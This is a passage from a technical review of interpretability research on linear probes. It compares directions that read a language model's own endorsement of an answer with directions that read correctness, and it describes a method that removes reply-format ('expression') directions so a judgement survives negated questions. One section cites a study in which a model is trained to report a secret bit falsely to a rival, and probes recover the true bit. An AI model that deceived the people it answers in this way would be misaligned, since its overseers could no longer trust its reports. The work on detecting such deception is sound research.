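| B, correct and rejected | (1, −2) | −6 |
| C, wrong and endorsed | (−1, 2) | 6 |
| D, wrong and rejected | (−1, −2) | −10 |

If a test contained only groups A and D, this direction would look like a perfect detector of correct answers.

In the example, W_truth is (2, 0), which gives B a score of 2 and C a score of −2, so it ranks the conflict cases correctly. It can still fail if c and e are not perpendicular. With both of length one, its score for B minus its score for C is

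4α² − 4αβ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between them (own derivation). At strengths of 1 and 2, the ranking reverses when the angle is less than 60 degrees. Averaging over the four groups therefore balances the labels but does not guarantee a direction that detects correctness.

### Transfer between maths and films

Lu computed each direction in one domain and tested it on conflict cases from the other. The AUROCs below are averages over layers 40% to 80% of the way through each model. The third column shows results for the class-mean direction between correct and wrong answers, which needs only dataset labels.

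| Model | Training → test | Class-mean direction from dataset labels ranks C above B | Opinion direction predicts the self-label | Correctness direction predicts the dataset label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths → films | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → maths | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths → films | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → maths | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
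| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths → films | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → maths | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Maths → films | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films → maths | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The class-mean direction ranks wrong answers the model endorsed above correct answers it rejected in all eight rows, although Lu computed it without any self-labels. In six of those rows, its AUROC is within 0.03 of the opinion direction's, so training on correctness predicted the model's opinion almost as well as training on the opinion itself.

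The correctness direction's AUROC for the dataset label is below 0.5 in every row. The two labels are opposites on conflict cases, so an AUROC of 0.300 for the dataset label is an AUROC of 0.700 for the self-label. This means the correctness direction predicts the model's opinion with AUROCs between 0.559 and 0.833 (own calculation). Lu found similar results within each domain, so a change of domain is not the only cause. On questions left out of training, the opinion direction scored between 0.649 and 0.915, while the correctness direction scored above 0.5 only for Llama on maths (0.693).

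The tendency of the two labels to agree can't be the whole explanation. The correctness direction gives all four groups equal weight, so agreement between the labels cannot bias it. The labels also agree on only 55% to 75% of the answers, depending on the model and domain (own calculation). Agreement is lowest for OLMo on maths, and the class-mean direction computed from those answers has the strongest reversal, 0.874.

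The self-label may be too coarse. If endorsed answers had an average "yes" probability of 0.99 when right and 0.80 when wrong, subtracting group C from group A would leave some of the difference in opinion in the correctness direction. This is conjecture, but Lu could test it by matching right and wrong answers on the probability of "yes" before averaging.

The correctness signal is weak but present. In another analysis, Lu used all four groups and compared answers to the same question. Correct answers scored higher than wrong ones along the correctness direction in all eight transfers, but endorsement raised the score two to four times as much as correctness did (own calculation from the reported coefficients).

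### Familiar questions, fluent answers and other explanations

Comparing answers to the same question matters because the conflict cases in groups B and C mostly come from different questions. Each question has one right and one wrong answer. If the model endorses both, the wrong one goes into group C, and if it rejects both, the right one goes into group B. Between 82% and 100% of the conflict cases come from questions where the model gave both answers the same verdict (own calculation). A direction that only measured how familiar a question seems to the model could therefore rank C above B without assessing the answers.

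Lu compared two answers to the same question, which removes anything the question adds equally to both, and endorsement still had the larger effect. Lu also recomputed the directions from the differences between the two answers to each question, and the results barely changed. Familiarity may contribute to the AUROCs in the table, but it does not explain the whole pattern.

A second possibility is that the model endorses answers that are easy for it to produce, and the probe detects this fluency. Lu measured fluency as the average log-probability of the tokens in each response. Among the film conflict cases, the correct but rejected answers tended to be more probable in all four models, so fluency measured this way would predict the opposite of the observed ranking. Among the maths cases, the endorsed answers tended to be more probable, most clearly for OLMo (an AUROC of 0.768). Removing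 the effects of probability and length from the scores reduced OLMo's gap between the opinion direction and the correctness direction on maths from 0.334 to 0.180. The gap remained clearly above zero in all eight transfers.

The gap persisted when Lu matched the conflict cases on the number of tokens, so length alone does not explain it either. It was also larger than the gaps from random directions or from directions computed with shuffled labels. With no confidence threshold, the gap was positive in 228 of 280 combinations of model, layer and transfer, compared with 252 when answers needed a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3.

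The directions also transferred to two tests that Lu did not use to compute them: MMLU, which has four-option exam questions, and a two-option version of TruthfulQA. Across 16 combinations of model, training domain and test, the opinion direction scored between 0.544 and 0.823, while the correctness direction scored between 0.206 and 0.487. In these tests Lu inserted each option letter as if the model had chosen it, so the verdicts are about proposed answers rather than ones the model wrote.

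To check whether the direction merely measures a readiness to say "yes", Lu also had the models in these tests reply X for a correct answer and Y for a wrong one, then swapped the letters and averaged the results. The opinion direction still had the advantage in all 16 combinations, although the evidence was inconclusive in four, which involved only 13 or 4 correct but rejected answers.

### What an endorsement may contain

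Lu leaves open whether the direction reflects an assessment of correctness or something like commitment to an answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) reports results from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, that fit commitment. Tran trained a probe to predict whether the model's first answers were correct, then kept the probe fixed while a simulated user continued the conversation. When the user only repeated the request, 81 wrong answers to trivia questions stayed wrong, yet the probe's score rose for nearly all of them. The score also rose when the model switched to a correct answer that the user had supplied, but fell when the model gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

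A probe for correctness should not score an answer higher just because the model has repeated it. But the pattern did not hold on new questions for four of the other models that Tran tested, and only Llama-3-8B, with shortened answers, gave some support. *PAIR* (2026), a study of AI agents, also constructed cases in which a correct continuation fit the preceding text worse than an incorrect one. Its ordinary probes tracked fit with the text rather than correctness. A probe could therefore score a mistake as correct because it is consistent with an error made earlier in the task.

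The opinion may also be part of something much broader than beliefs about answers. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option". The direction along which its activations varied most predicted its stance with a correlation of 0.892. When they applied this direction to the pleasantness of words, the scores correlated at 0.964 with those from a direction computed for pleasant and unpleasant words. For simple facts about the order of letters, the correlation with scores from a direction computed for true and false statements was 0.995.

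The correlation of 0.995 is weaker evidence than it looks, because if true and false statements form two tight clusters, any two directions that separate the clusters will produce strongly correlated scores, even if the directions differ. The interventions are better evidence. Pushing activations along the direction changed the model's choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but had no clear effect on choices between neutral words like "apple" and "banana". It also changed the model's verdicts on facts, and the model adapted its reasoning to match. For instance, the model defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet by writing that "i" comes before "h".

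All eight models in that study showed similar effects on their stances. In the smaller ones, the direction matched the model's own answers better than the correct answers, much as Lu later found. Unlike Lu's directions, this one comes from activations recorded after the model had been asked for a judgement. It may therefore reflect the model preparing a favourable or unfavourable reply, as well as the opinion it forms of an answer without being asked.

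### Evidence of separate correctness information

Other researchers have found information about correctness that does not transfer between domains. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own activations predict its mistakes better than another model's activations do. They trained probes on both sets of activations, taken at the last token of the question, before any answer. Overall, the model's own activations had little or no advantage, partly because different models often fail on the same questions. The models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions.

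On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations did predict its mistakes better than the other model's activations. This held for all three models on three factual datasets, but there was still no advantage on maths. The advantage on factual questions first appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the layers. Ashuach and colleagues attribute it to differences in what each model remembers.

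The effect is small, though. In the comparison that included a larger model, the gains on two of the factual datasets, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, were between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. The published percentages imply that the models' own probes scored only about 0.48 to 0.57 on these questions (own calculation).

These results do not contradict Lu's, because the disagreement is between two models, not between a model's answer and its opinion of that answer. A probe that reads only the question cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. It may still detect that the model knows little about an actor, which would also lower the model's confidence. In the factual datasets, the names and nouns in a question, without its grammar, were enough to produce much of the probes' performance. So Ashuach and colleagues have good evidence that a model's activations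 contain information about its own knowledge, but that information could still be part of the model's opinion.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) seems harder to reconcile with Lu. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B, before instruction tuning, predicted how often the model answered a question correctly, with a correlation of 0.80. The probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the direction for the model's stated confidence. If correctness and confidence lie along separate directions, a correctness probe should pass Lu's test.

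The labels differ, however. The share of correct answers over repeated attempts measures how hard a question is for the model, and it is the same for every answer to that question. Lu compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so the question's difficulty cannot distinguish them. A model's activations may contain a good estimate of how likely it is to answer a question correctly, but little about whether a particular answer is right. A confidence rating is also a different kind of judgement from a yes or no.

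### Choosing between self-labels and dataset labels

Self-labels are the right choice for a researcher who wants to know a model's opinion. Lu's results suggest that a direction computed from self-labels can work in a new domain, which supports LeVi and colleagues' decision to train on verdicts. Since self-labels reproduce the model's mistakes, a probe built from them should not be used to check what the model knows.

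For correctness, dataset labels are necessary but not sufficient. A detector of false answers is most useful when the model is confident and wrong, because asking the model would fail there. These are the group C answers, to which the class-mean directions in Lu's experiment tended to give higher scores than to correct answers that the model doubted. An overall AUROC can conceal this, so researchers should report results on the conflict cases separately. (The disputed malicious prompts of LeVi and colleagues are conflict cases of this kind.)

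Training data should also include conflict cases. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a game in which a model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and must report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so we can't tell which of the two a probe trained only on those conversations reads. In a Gemma model trained to play the game, such a probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit when the model spoke to rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000, so the information was not gone.

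That success is easier than detecting false answers to ordinary questions, because the prompt states the secret bit and the model only has to retain it. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples. Lu's correctness direction reversed even though the data used to compute it included the conflict cases. However, that direction is a difference between averages. Lu did not test a trained classifier, which might find a better direction, so the results do not rule out a linear probe that reads correctness.

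The results also apply to a narrow set of answers. Depending on the model and domain, only 3% to 43% of the questions had a right and a wrong answer that both received confident verdicts (own calculation). The sample leaves out any question that a model always answers correctly or always answers with the same mistake. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may represent correctness more clearly. Lu did not intervene on the activations, so we don't know whether the models use the opinion direction when they give their verdicts.

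## Separating a judgement from how it is expressed

If a model judges an answer to be right, it should output "yes" to "Is the proposed answer correct?" and "no" to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?". A probe trained on activations from the first question may detect the judgement, or only that the model is about to output "yes". Jang and colleagues compared activations for the same input under many such instructions, treated the differences that recur across inputs as expression, and removed them from the probe.

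Their four main models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each model answered about 800 questions from each of four sets (school maths, exam questions, science and trivia). It then received a question, its own answer and an instruction to judge that answer. Two of the 16 combinations of model and dataset had too few wrong answers, leaving the 14 mentioned earlier. The researchers also tested judgements of entailment and safety, with 1,000 examples each.

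The instruction comes after the input here, so the activation is A(p‖Q), whereas LeVi and colleagues record A(Q‖p). Putting the instruction last makes the comparison cleaner, because it cannot change the vectors of the question and the proposed answer. Jang and colleagues read the activation after the final layer, at the last token before the verdict.

Their probe is the class-mean direction w, computed from dataset labels under the ordinary yes-or-no question. They keep it fixed when they change the instruction. (Since it comes from dataset labels, it may partly follow the model's opinion, as Lu's directions did.)

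### Finding the expression subspace

The method for finding the subspace works like this:

1. Record the activation for each input under five forms of reply: yes or no, true or false, A or B with A for "correct", A or B with B for "correct", and a full sentence.
2. For each input, subtract the activations of every pair of forms. Using entailment and safety examples, also subtract the activation under the negated question from the one under the affirmative question.
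3. Centre the differences, which means subtracting the average difference of each set from every member of that set.
4. Stack the centred differences into a matrix D and apply singular value decomposition, D = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are directions, sorted by how much the differences vary along them.
5. Keep the first k columns as the matrix E. To choose k, estimate the directions separately on two halves of the data and take the largest k for which both halves give nearly the same subspace (a cosine of at least 0.95 for every principal angle between them).
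6. Remove the part of w that lies in this subspace, w′ = (I − EEᵀ)w.

The columns of E span the expression subspace, and Jang and colleagues call the score w′ · a the isolated judgement. The median k was eight, in a space of several thousand dimensions.

Centring removes any effect an instruction has equally on all inputs, which does not change the AUROC. An instruction can worsen the ranking only if it affects some inputs differently from others, and the decomposition is meant to find these uneven effects.

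An invented example with two numbers shows how the projection works. The first number represents the judgement, and the second represents how strongly the model leans towards "yes".

| Model's judgement of the answer | Question | Activation | Score with w | Score with w′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct? | (1, 3) | 20 | 2 |
| Wrong | Correct? | (−1, −3) | −20 | −2 |
| Right | Incorrect? | (1, −3) | −16 | 2 |
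| Wrong | Incorrect? | (−1, 3) | 16 | −2 |

From the first two rows, w = (1, 3) − (−1, −3) = (2, 6). Because most of its weight is on the second number, w ranks the answers correctly under the ordinary question and in reverse order under the negated one.

Subtracting the activations of the same answer gives (1, 3) − (1, −3) = (0, 6) for the first answer and (0, −6) for the second. Their average is zero, so centring changes nothing. Both differences lie along (0, 1), which becomes the only column of E. Then

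EEᵀw = (0, 6) and w′ = (2, 6) − (0, 6) = (2, 0).

The new direction ranks the answers correctly under both questions. The decomposition finds the subspace without labels, because (0, 6) and (0, −6) lie on the same line whichever of them belongs to the right answer. The probe w still needs labels.

### Negated and reversed questions

The table compares AUROCs for dataset labels. The probe in the last column is a class-mean direction trained and tested on the same instruction.

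| Judgement | Instruction | Model's margin | Original probe | Isolated judgement | Probe trained on this instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Ordinary | 0.788 | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.815 |
| Correctness | Negated | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Correctness | "No" means correct | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
| Correctness | "False" means correct | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 |
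| Correctness | "0" means correct | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 |
| Entailment | Ordinary | 0.864 | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| Entailment | Negated | 0.627 | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Safety | Ordinary | 0.894 | 0.903 | 0.902 | 0.903 |
| Safety | Negated | 0.782 | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |

Under negation, the original probe did no better than chance on entailment and safety, and removing the expression subspace restored nearly all of its accuracy. For correctness, about half of the squared length of w lay in this subspace, yet removing it did not lower the AUROC under the ordinary question. The model's tendency to say "yes" was useful to the probe there but not necessary.

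Jang and colleagues describe the negated correctness question as held out, but negation in general was not, because the subspace was partly based on negated questions about entailment and safety. With only the five forms of reply in the estimate, the AUROC under the negated correctness question was 0.733. The reversed answers are a stricter test, because no pair in the estimate made "no" or "false" mean "correct" by swapping the words alone. But the negation pairs alone still raised the AUROC for "No means correct" from 0.640 to 0.777. Negating a question and swapping its answers therefore seem to affect many of the same directions.

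A supervised baseline did about as well. It is the class-mean direction of activations pooled from both A-or-B formats, so each letter means "correct" half the time and the preference for a letter cancels out. Its AUROC was 0.794 under negation, and 0.789, 0.771 and 0.804 when "no", "false" and "0" meant "correct". The researchers consider it an advantage that their method needs no labels from a second reply format. The advantage is small here because the dataset label belongs to the proposed answer and stays the same when the instruction changes, so the labels used for w can be reused for the second format.

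Logistic regression was less sensitive to negation than the class-mean direction (0.732 against 0.650) but more sensitive to harmless changes. When the reply changed from yes or no to A or B, logistic regression scored 0.774 and the class-mean direction scored 0.798.

Someone who only wants the judgement can usually just ask the ordinary question and read the margin. The isolated judgement under the negated question was slightly better than that margin for correctness, worse for entailment and about equal for safety. The method is more useful for finding out why a model's answer was wrong.

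Two results for Qwen models show how differently the verdict and the probe can fail.

| Model and dataset | Margin, negated question | Original probe | Isolated judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, trivia | 0.853 | 0.174 | 0.829 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exam questions | 0.351 | 0.733 | 0.767 |

The larger model correctly switched from "yes" to "no" when the question said "incorrect", which caused errors in a probe that had learned to detect "yes". The smaller model mostly answered as if the question still said "correct", so its verdicts were wrong, but its activations stayed close to those the probe was trained on. Jang and colleagues found the same tendency across all 14 combinations, with the probe's AUROC generally falling further the more often a model gave the reply that the negated question called for (a rank correlation of 0.62).

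Newer models also have trouble with negation, at least in open questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) changed questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" to ask what is not the capital. On questions the models had answered correctly in the original form, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer about 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. Open models made this mistake more often when they were more confident in the original answer.

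The subspace also worked with other instructions and models. When Jang and colleagues applied it to five new wordings unrelated to the original ones, the isolated judgement reached an AUROC of 0.792 under negation, against 0.652 for the original probe. They added Gemma-2-9B after settling the method and recording their predictions, and its AUROC rose from 0.545 to 0.798. In Qwen2.5-32B, negation reduced the original probe's AUROC from 0.804 to 0.42, while the isolated judgement stayed within 0.007 of a probe trained on the negated question. Negation lowered OLMo-2-7B's AUROC by no more than 0.03, so there was little to correct.

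### The model's own verdict as the label

Jang and colleagues repeated the test with self-labels, using no dataset labels at any stage. They computed w from the model's verdicts on the ordinary question and removed the expression subspace as before. Then they recorded activations under the negated question and tried to predict the model's answers to the ordinary question from them.

The original probe's median AUROC was 0.354, so it usually predicted the wrong verdict. The isolated judgement's median was 0.924. The isolated judgement predicted the judgement expressed by the model's answer to the negated question less well, with a median of 0.675. When the two verdicts expressed opposite judgements, it predicted the original verdict with a median AUROC of 0.953. The researchers conclude that the judgement can still be read when the verdict changes.

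The last figure is weaker evidence than it seems. When two such verdicts express opposite judgements, the model has answered "yes" to both questions or "no" to both. On these inputs, its margin under the negated question would therefore predict the original verdict with an AUROC of 1 (own derivation). A probe that detected only the next word would also pass this test.

The inputs on which the model correctly switches its word are a harder test, because a probe for the word would rank them backwards. Qwen2.5-14B's verdicts expressed the same judgement on 78.5% of the trivia questions, so it must have switched its word on those. On the whole set, the original probe scored 0.085 and the isolated judgement scored 0.933. On the questions where the model repeated its word, the isolated judgement scored 0.995. A word detector could not do well on both groups, so these results are good evidence for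 a judgement that is separate from the reply.

### Before and after the question

Jang and colleagues' closest comparison between a bare input and an input followed by a question is the one mentioned earlier. The AUROC rose from 0.741 at the end of the proposed answer to 0.812 after the judgement question and 0.818 just before the verdict. In all 14 combinations, it was higher just before the verdict than at the end of the proposed answer.

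These figures come from three separate probes, each trained at its own position. When Jang and colleagues applied the first probe unchanged at the other two positions, its AUROC fell to 0.703 after the question and 0.730 before the verdict. The question therefore makes the judgement easier to read but also changes the direction along which a probe must read it, as it did for truth directions. A researcher who trained a probe on bare inputs and reused it after adding a question could easily conclude that the question had made the judgement harder to read.

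The gain did not depend on specifying the form of the reply only after the question. In the three models that followed prompts with the form specified first, the AUROC was 0.808 after the question and 0.823 before the verdict. But the paper reports no comparison with an unrelated question, so some of the gain may come from having more tokens after the answer.

### Where in the model expression takes over

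Jang and colleagues also computed the class-mean direction at five depths and tested each one under other instructions. All the figures are for correctness.

| Share of layers passed | Original probe, ordinary question | Original probe, "No" means correct | Original probe, negated question | Isolated judgement, negated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.699 | 0.700 | 0.699 | 0.702 |
| 50% | 0.786 | 0.781 | 0.783 | 0.784 |
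| 75% | 0.818 | 0.756 | 0.756 | 0.818 |
| 90% | 0.813 | 0.648 | 0.632 | 0.811 |
| 100% | 0.815 | 0.640 | 0.650 | 0.802 |

The instruction has almost no effect on the original probe halfway through the model. Under negation, reading the activation there recovers about 88% of the gain from isolating the judgement at the final layer (own calculation). A researcher who can choose the layer may therefore not need the subspace. LeVi and colleagues read their activations after the final layer, where the form of the reply interferes most.

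The steering experiment supports this account of the layers. At 75% of the depth, Jang and colleagues added the class-mean direction in units of one standard deviation of the activations along it. Each unit raised the score of the reply meaning "correct", relative to the one meaning "incorrect", by 2.39 logits in the yes-or-no format, 1.30 when A meant "correct" and 0.46 when B did. The actual answers changed only modestly. Moving from one unit below zero to one unit above raised the share of "correct" verdicts by 9.3 percentage points in the yes-or-no format and by 2.7 when B meant "correct".

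A direction that represented only the judgement would have the same effect whichever letter meant "correct". If each effect is a judgement part plus or minus a preference for the letter A, the judgement part is (1.30 + 0.46)/2 = 0.88 and the letter part is (1.30 − 0.46)/2 = 0.42. At half depth, where the effects were 0.61 and 0.49, the letter part is 0.06 (own calculations). At 90% of the depth, the effect with B for "correct" was −0.16, so a push towards "correct" favoured the letter for "incorrect". The researchers steered with the original direction, not the isolated one, so we don't know whether the model uses the isolated judgement to reach its verdict.

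In experiments with multiple-choice questions, two models similarly seemed to choose an option first and attach its letter later. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes to identify the winning option just after a model had processed the last of four options. When they reassigned the letters but left the options in place, the middle-layer probes still found the position of the winning option but no longer its letter. The letter became readable in the late layers, at the tokens just before the reply.

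Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for the components that cause a judgement. They had five models judge the same texts with a rating from 1 to 5 and with a label such as yes or no, and traced which connections affected the result. Both formats relied on shared components in the middle and later layers, followed by a separate branch for each format. In one comparison on Gemma-3-12B, three of 17 attention heads (parts of the attention step) served both formats, nine served only the rating and five only the label. Switching off the shared components ruined the ratings. In four of the five models, it lowered scores on most knowledge tests no more than switching off random components did. But Llama-3.1-8B's score on a medical test fell from 76% to 47%, so the shared components are used for more than judging.

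A different kind of negation disturbs probes in the early layers. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, studied plain statements with and without "not", and approximated each activation as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G separates true statements from false ones, whether they are affirmative or negated. The direction t_P also separates them, but in the opposite order when they are negated.

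Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explained in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7 of 32, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%. They were equal at layer 12, and by the middle layers t_G explained more. Jang and colleagues found the reverse order, probably because the two negations have different effects. A "not" inside a statement changes whether the statement is true, so the model has to take it into account before it can judge. The word "incorrect" in a later question only changes which reply fits the judgement.

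Experiments by Yoon and colleagues suggest how an instruction could leave a ranking intact in the middle layers and disturb it later. In a middle layer of Gemma-3-12B, adding "not" moved the last token's activation in nearly the same direction for every question, with an average cosine of 0.853 to the mean change. They analysed only questions on which the model had negated successfully. A change that is nearly the same for all inputs has little effect on their ranking. But this change caused later layers to suppress the original answer, which differs from question to question. Subtracting the mean change restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. If "incorrect" works the same way, centring would remove the early, uniform signal, and the decomposition would find its later effects. This is conjecture, because Yoon and colleagues studied open questions rather than judgements.

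### Ruling out simpler explanations

To test whether removing any few directions from the probe would have helped, Jang and colleagues removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions as the expression subspace, and the AUROC did not change. This is a weak control, since eight random directions out of 4,096 contain only about 0.2% of a probe's squared length on average (own calculation). They also removed the directions along which the activations themselves vary most. These contained 98.8% of the probe's squared length, and removing them lowered the median AUROC under negation by 0.087, while removing the expression subspace raised it by 0.093.

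Another possibility is that the subspace merely identifies which instruction the model received. To test this, they used a method from *LEACE* (2023) to edit the activations as little as possible so that no linear classifier could recover the instruction from them. The median AUROC under negation barely changed, from 0.694 to 0.695, and remained below the 0.805 for the isolated judgement.

Erasing the instruction's identity didn't help because it equalises the average activations across instructions, whereas the damage comes from changes that differ between inputs and can cancel in the average. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that, for a property with two values, the method removes at most one direction, and none if the property is uncorrelated with the activations. In the example with two numbers, the average activation is (0, 0) under both questions, so the method erases nothing,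 even though the probe fails completely under negation.

A more serious worry is that the instruction changes the judgement itself. The paired differences would then contain judgement as well as expression, and the projection would remove both. To test this, the researchers estimated the subspace again using only pairs in which the model expressed the same judgement under both instructions. Between 44% and 74% of the negation pairs remained, depending on the model. The isolated judgement's median AUROC under negation was 0.784, slightly below the 0.805 from all pairs but far above the original probe's 0.694. Changes of judgement are therefore not the main source of the subspace. Smaller changes may remain in the differences, though, because the model can express the same judgement under both instructions while being much less sure of it under one.

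### Two subtractions with different results

LeVi and colleagues read a judgement from the difference between two activations, whereas Jang and colleagues treat such differences as something to remove. These approaches are compatible, because the two subtractions hold different things fixed. The following is this report's own interpretation. Suppose an activation is roughly a sum of three parts:

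A ≈ content + judgement + expression.

Content is what the model represents about the input whatever the question. Judgement is the assessment that the question calls for, and expression is the preparation of a particular reply. A bare input has content but no question to judge, so subtracting it gives

A(Q‖p) − A(p) ≈ judgement + expression.

Two forms of the same question share the content and the judgement, so subtracting one form's activations from the other's leaves mainly the difference in expression. The following invented example uses one number for each part of the activations.

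| Object | Bare word | "Is it found in the desert?" | "Is it absent from the desert?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| camel | (5, 0, 0) | (5, 1, 3) | (5, 1, −3) |
| piano | (2, 0, 0) | (2, −1, −3) | (2, −1, 3) |

The activation shift for the ordinary question is (0, 1, 3) for camel and (0, −1, −3) for piano. The second number represents the judgement, and the third, which is larger in size, represents the coming "yes" or "no". The difference between the shifts for the two questions is (0, 0, 6) for camel and (0, 0, −6) for piano, which no longer contains the judgement.

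A probe trained on shifts from a single yes-or-no question can therefore use either part, because "found in the desert" and "about to say yes" always go together. LeVi and colleagues asked no negated questions, so their results cannot separate the two. A simple test would be to ask whether each object is absent from the desert and apply the existing probes without retraining. If a probe reads the judgement, it should still rank the camel above the piano.

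*Causal Tongue-Tie* uses a third kind of subtraction, which changes the input but keeps the form of the question. Each pair contained a question about whether one thing causes another and the same question with cause and effect swapped, which reversed the correct answer. Like Jang and colleagues, the paper used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of the differences in activations within pairs, but it treated those directions as the signal. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing them near the final layer eliminated 96.3% of the difference between the model's predictions for the two versions, across 30 pairs. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. By the sum above, these directions should contain both judgement and expression, because the expected reply changes with the answer.

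The three-part sum is an approximation that fails in several situations. The AUROC of 0.741 before the question suggests that the raw activation may already contain part of the judgement. It may also contain preparation for a reply to the bare input. Subtracting it then doesn't leave exactly the judgement plus its expression.

The parts are also not independent. The judgement depends on the question and the input together, so it is part of the remainder that the Interaction variant is meant to capture. Expression depends on the judgement, because the model has to judge whether the answer is right before it can choose between "yes" and "no". The formula of Bürger and colleagues represents this dependence as the product τp. The projection can handle such a product as long as the product has its own direction.

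If the directions for judgement and expression overlap, removing one also removes part of the other. This could explain why the isolated judgement still scored 0.024 below a specially trained probe when "no" meant "correct". Some expression outside the subspace would have the same effect.

Finally, the content may cancel less well when the instruction comes first, as in the experiments of LeVi and colleagues, because the model may process "camel" differently after "found" than after "absent". The difference between the two questions would then contain some content, and removing an expression subspace estimated from it could remove content as well as the form of the reply.
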